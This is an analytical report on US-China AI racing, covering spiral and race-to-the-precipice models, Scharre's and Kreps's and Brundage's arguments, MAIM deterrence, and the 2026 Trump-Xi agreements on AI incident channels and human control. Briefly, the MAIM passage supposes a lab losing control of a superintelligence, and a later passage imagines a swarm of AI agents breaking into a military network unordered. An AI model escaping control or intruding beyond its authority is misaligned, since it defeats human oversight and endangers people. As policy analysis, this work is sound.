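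| Undecided | Stamos, June 2026: China may have excellent private models | No outsider can test them |
| Undecided | Chinese military thinkers, 2017: American AI may leave China further behind | No public test compares the two forces |

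## Whether misjudgement drives racing and whether openness slows it

A ministry's cautious planning figure for a rival's capabilities does little harm until the ministry builds to match it. The rival then sees some of the buildup but none of the reasoning behind it, and raises its own figure.

### How the spiral works

Suppose two states each have a strength of 10, and each feels safe with at least half of what it is preparing to face. Each correctly puts the other's strength at 10. With the smaller uncertainty in the earlier planning example (a sigma of 0.3), each prepares for 13, needs 6.5 and builds nothing. With the larger one (a sigma of 1), each prepares for 23, needs nearly 12 and builds the difference. Now that both have nearly 12, each prepares for 27 and needs more than 13. In every round, their strength grows by a factor of

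0.5 × 2.32 ≈ 1.16,

and after ten rounds each has more than four times what it started with.

Both states' middle estimates of each other are right in every round, so uncertainty and caution are enough to drive the spiral without misjudgement. Misjudgement changes the spiral's speed. If each state overrates the other by a fifth, the factor rises to about 1.39, and if each underrates the other by a fifth, it falls to 0.93 and nobody builds.

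Each state's goals also matter. A state that insists on matching its planning figure in full will build even with the smaller uncertainty, because 13 is more than 10. A state that wants to lead for its own reasons will build regardless of what it believes about its rival.

### Racing for other reasons

Such reasons are easy to find in AI. The company with the best model wins customers and investors, and a government can expect faster economic growth. Prestige is another reason. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

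One test of whether fear drives a race is what happens when the fear turns out to be wrong. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes him to show how uncertainty about a rival can push a state to hurry. But the Manhattan Project continued even after American investigators had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was far from having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist on the project known to have resigned because of that finding.

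The missile gap ended in much the same way. The United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961, when its analysts corrected their overestimate of the Soviet force, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Some of this buildup was sensible preparation, since the Soviet Union did build a large force later. Still, in both cases fear helped start a race that continued after better information arrived.

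### Scharre's objection

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, objected to the phrase "AI arms race". He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic pressures. Military spending normally grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent.

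Military spending on AI was far below that level. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Companies spent much more on AI, but mostly not on weapons.

Spending has grown since. For the financial year that ended in September 2026, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.3 percent of a defence request of roughly $1 trillion. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because it includes many drones. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025. In January 2026 Trump called for an American military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027. That increase would easily exceed Wallace's threshold on the American side, though AI would account for only part of it. Scharre's conclusion about AI spending therefore seems to hold.

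But this definition may miss competition that happens outside defence budgets. If companies develop the most important models and armed forces then adopt them, two countries could race as hard as they can while spending 1 percent of their defence budgets on military AI. Scharre did see risks in the competition, which he called a security dilemma, and he worried that belief in a race would lead armed forces to skimp on testing.

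Developers sometimes cut safety testing short even when they have no rival to fear. Developers of the American V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a well-known theoretical paper, suggests that competitors in a race would not necessarily be safer if they knew more about each other. It models several teams, which could be companies or states, competing to build the first powerful AI.

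Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

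Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the laggard accepts defeat, the laggard can expect (1 − e) × s. To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it can then expect about s − Δ. Overtaking does not pay as long as

s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if the lead is large enough. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a lead of 1, the chance of disaster is zero.

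When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can take precautions because it will probably win anyway. Only weak teams take large risks, so a dangerous winner emerges only if both teams are weak. For large µ, this is less likely than the two teams being close in capability. Teams take the fewest risks when they know no one's capability, including their own, because none can tell whether skipping precautions would help.

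The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only itself | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowing the rival's capability makes the milder rivals in the first row safer but the bitter enemies in the last two rows less safe. The last two columns are the relevant ones because the United States and China both know a good deal about their own AI.

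This theory compares knowledge with ignorance but leaves out misjudgement, since nobody in it is systematically wrong about a rival. To see what a mistake would do, suppose e is 1 and the true lead is 0.8. A leader who knows this chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. A leader who overrates the laggard and thinks the lead is only 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

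Suppose the true lead is 0.2 and the leader thinks it is 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the laggard, if it expects this, wins with a level just under 0.6. The chance of disaster is about 40 percent, half what it would be if the leader knew the true lead. The leader loses the race by underestimating its rival, but the outcome is safer for everyone, at least if the laggard is not mistaken too.

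Overestimating a rival could also make a state give up, if it came to think the race was lost. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard which is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. People may be less patient. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which risky moves brought faster progress but also a growing risk to the player who made them. Falling behind drove players to take those risks. A government that wrongly believed it was behind might well do the same, though players in a laboratory have much less to lose.

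The teams also cannot make a deal. Verification would let them check each other's precautions as well as their capabilities, and two teams that could see and enforce a high level of safety would not need to undercut each other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy, which sometimes helps in their theory, can hinder such agreements.

### When a small lead decides the race

In that theory the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for it by giving the first state a chance of winning equal to

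e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)).

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety, and m is "decisiveness", or how much a small lead matters. If k₁ is 0.1 higher than k₂, the first state has a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, a 65 percent chance when m is 6 and a 99 percent chance when m is 50.

Luck changes how information affects the safety of the race. When m is low, neither state gains much by cutting corners, and the race is safer when the states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. When m is high and the states are bitter enemies, a close race is more dangerous if the rivals know each other's capabilities, as in the earlier conclusion. In the main example, the effect reverses at an m of about 6.

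Decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. It was unclear whether extra effort would bring a bomb any closer, and researchers in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between a moratorium and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It suggests that certainty about what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident leader to race.

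The value of openness in AI depends partly on whether a small lead can become decisive. Amodei's view of AI progress implies that it can, while Vaynman and Volpe doubt it. If it can, showing two close rivals how close they are might make both less careful. Otherwise, openness should make the race safer.

Historical cases cannot yet settle whether misjudgement drives racing or whether openness slows it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race as a case where a state took large risks because its rival's capabilities were private and it wrongly thought it was far behind. In the space race, they argue, public knowledge that the contest was close also led to large risks. But both races began in 1957 with the same Soviet rocket, the SS-6, which was both a secret weapon and a public triumph. Since the same case could be classified either way, it is weak evidence for distinguishing two kinds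 of race.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If so, racing causes some of the secrecy that people blame for the race.

### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Two essays in the collection by Kreps and colleagues draw opposite conclusions about how fast to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but cannot tell who has what. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would shorten the period before AGI by developing it quickly and fairly openly,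 with governments able to see test results and the scale of training but not the full designs. Once AGI existed, rivals could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and so misread each other less.

Miles Brundage thinks haste is the danger. He points out that the three leading American companies' safety policies all let them relax their safeguards if others do. Companies had also cut outside testers' time to days or weeks, though two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for months. He fears that armies under the same pressure will automate too much, and that their systems might start a "flash war" before anyone could intervene.

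Kreps's argument depends on how much danger speed adds. Suppose the uncertain period would last 20 years, with a 2 percent chance of a disastrous miscalculation each year. The total risk is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

Halving the period cuts the risk to 18 percent if the yearly chance stays at 2 percent. But if hurrying doubles the yearly chance to 4 percent, the total risk is about 34 percent, no lower than before.

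Most of the benefit Kreps describes comes from openness, and speed could easily reduce it, because a company or government in a close race has more reason to hide its best work. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. Her timetable also looks slow now. She expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

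Brundage's evidence is stronger because it describes what competitors already do. It is also relevant to openness, because American AI companies can buy and test one another's products and still cut corners. Under their policies, a rival's lower standards can be a reason to lower their own. Armstrong and colleagues would predict much the same of close competitors who can see each other.

The two essays partly concern different disasters, though. Kreps worries mainly about a war that begins with a misunderstanding, which more information could prevent. Brundage worries about this too, but also about accidents and misuse, which can happen even when rivals understand each other perfectly. He wants common safety standards, ways to check compliance and incentives to take part, so his plan for reducing haste also requires considerable openness.

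### Attacking before it is too late

A state that thinks its rival is about to win might attack the rival's laboratories or data centres. It could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that this happens only if leaders want to attack and deterrence fails to stop them. Both conditions depend on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true.

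A rough calculation shows how. Suppose a government values the loss of the race at 100 and the cost of an attack, including retaliation, at 30. The attack has an even chance of preventing the loss. If p is the chance that the rival will otherwise win, attacking looks worthwhile when

p × 0.5 × 100 > 30,

or when p is above 60 percent. If the true chance is 20 percent and the government thinks it is 70, it attacks because of a mistake. If it thought losing would cost only 50, it would not attack even if it were certain to lose. Mueller accordingly advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces.

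He also thinks leaders rarely start large wars when they know the risks are high. China might prefer to let the United States make the breakthroughs and then copy them, in which case spying would serve it better than bombing. Small, deniable attacks are harder to deter, because the attacker may expect to go unidentified.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to use the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, it assumes that a state which built superintelligence would either keep control of it and threaten its rivals, or lose control and threaten everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came too close, and no state would try to build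 superintelligence because it would expect to be sabotaged.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that this depends on states seeing one another's progress, which is harder than the proposal assumes. A state may fail to notice a project that has crossed the line, or attack one that has not.

The size of the problem depends on how precise the estimates are. Suppose the line is at 100 and the middle estimate of a rival's progress is 60, which may be correct. With a sigma of 0.3, there is about a 4 percent chance that the rival has already crossed the line. With a sigma of 1, the chance is about 30 percent, even though the middle estimate is the same, and a nervous government might not wait to find out.

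Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. Under MAIM, states would have to act before a superintelligence exists, on the basis of test scores, chip counts and spies' reports. This evidence may also be out of date. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another theoretical study of the race, assumes that others see a developer's internal capabilities only after a delay, when it deploys them. A threat that depends on watching released models would come too late if the dangerous model were still inside the laboratory.

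MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that plans of this kind also require a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent anything more dangerous. There may be no such level if better methods let a developer get that far on a small, hidden cluster.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would accept a rival gaining a permanent advantage. The choice is then between a disorderly standoff and one that governments have tried to stabilise. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks states could simply opt out, but it does not make estimates of rivals' capabilities more accurate.

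The threat may even make them worse. Mueller lists concealment among the natural defences against a preventive attack, and Iraq turned to it after the bombing of Osirak. Mueller notes that a state could instead reassure its rivals by leaving its AI facilities exposed, but it cannot protect those facilities at the same time.

### The agreements between Trump and Xi

Governments can reduce some of these dangers without verification through confidence-building measures, which help rivals avoid misunderstandings without limiting what either may build. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis is the best-known example. For AI, Brundage suggests joint safety research, visits to laboratories and advance notice of major new models.

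Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) describe these steps in nearly the same words, though the American version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither account mentions limits or inspections.

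The United States and China had already discussed how to notify each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). If the swarm of OpenAI agents that Amodei described had broken into a Chinese military network, Washington could have used such a channel to tell Beijing at once that nobody had ordered the intrusion, though Beijing would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

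The channel gives neither side a better view of the other's capabilities, and Trump made clear he did not want to offer one. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By the best measurements that autumn, the lead in released models was six to nine months. If Trump meant what he said, he was underestimating China and racing anyway. He also gave the size of the lead as his reason for not opening up.

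US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat wider programme in a speech that November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that he warned the countries' interests would not always align.

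Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes. In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also described a narrower commitment, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. An army could keep the narrower promise while its drones chose individual targets by themselves.

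VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so no text settles which version the leaders meant. The Chinese account was even vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extends that principle to other forces.

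Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its commitment. No inspections are planned, and even inspectors would struggle to tell the two identical drones apart. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

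The competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the new rule also restricts Chinese companies from renting such chips remotely. Bessent saw no conflict between the tighter limits and the agreement on human control.

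Exchanging testing methods could do more to correct misjudgements than anything else the American and Chinese governments have discussed. If their testers used the same tasks and conditions, each government would at least know what the other's published scores meant, and neither would have to hand over a model. The next session of their dialogue was due by November, but neither government seems to have published any results from it.
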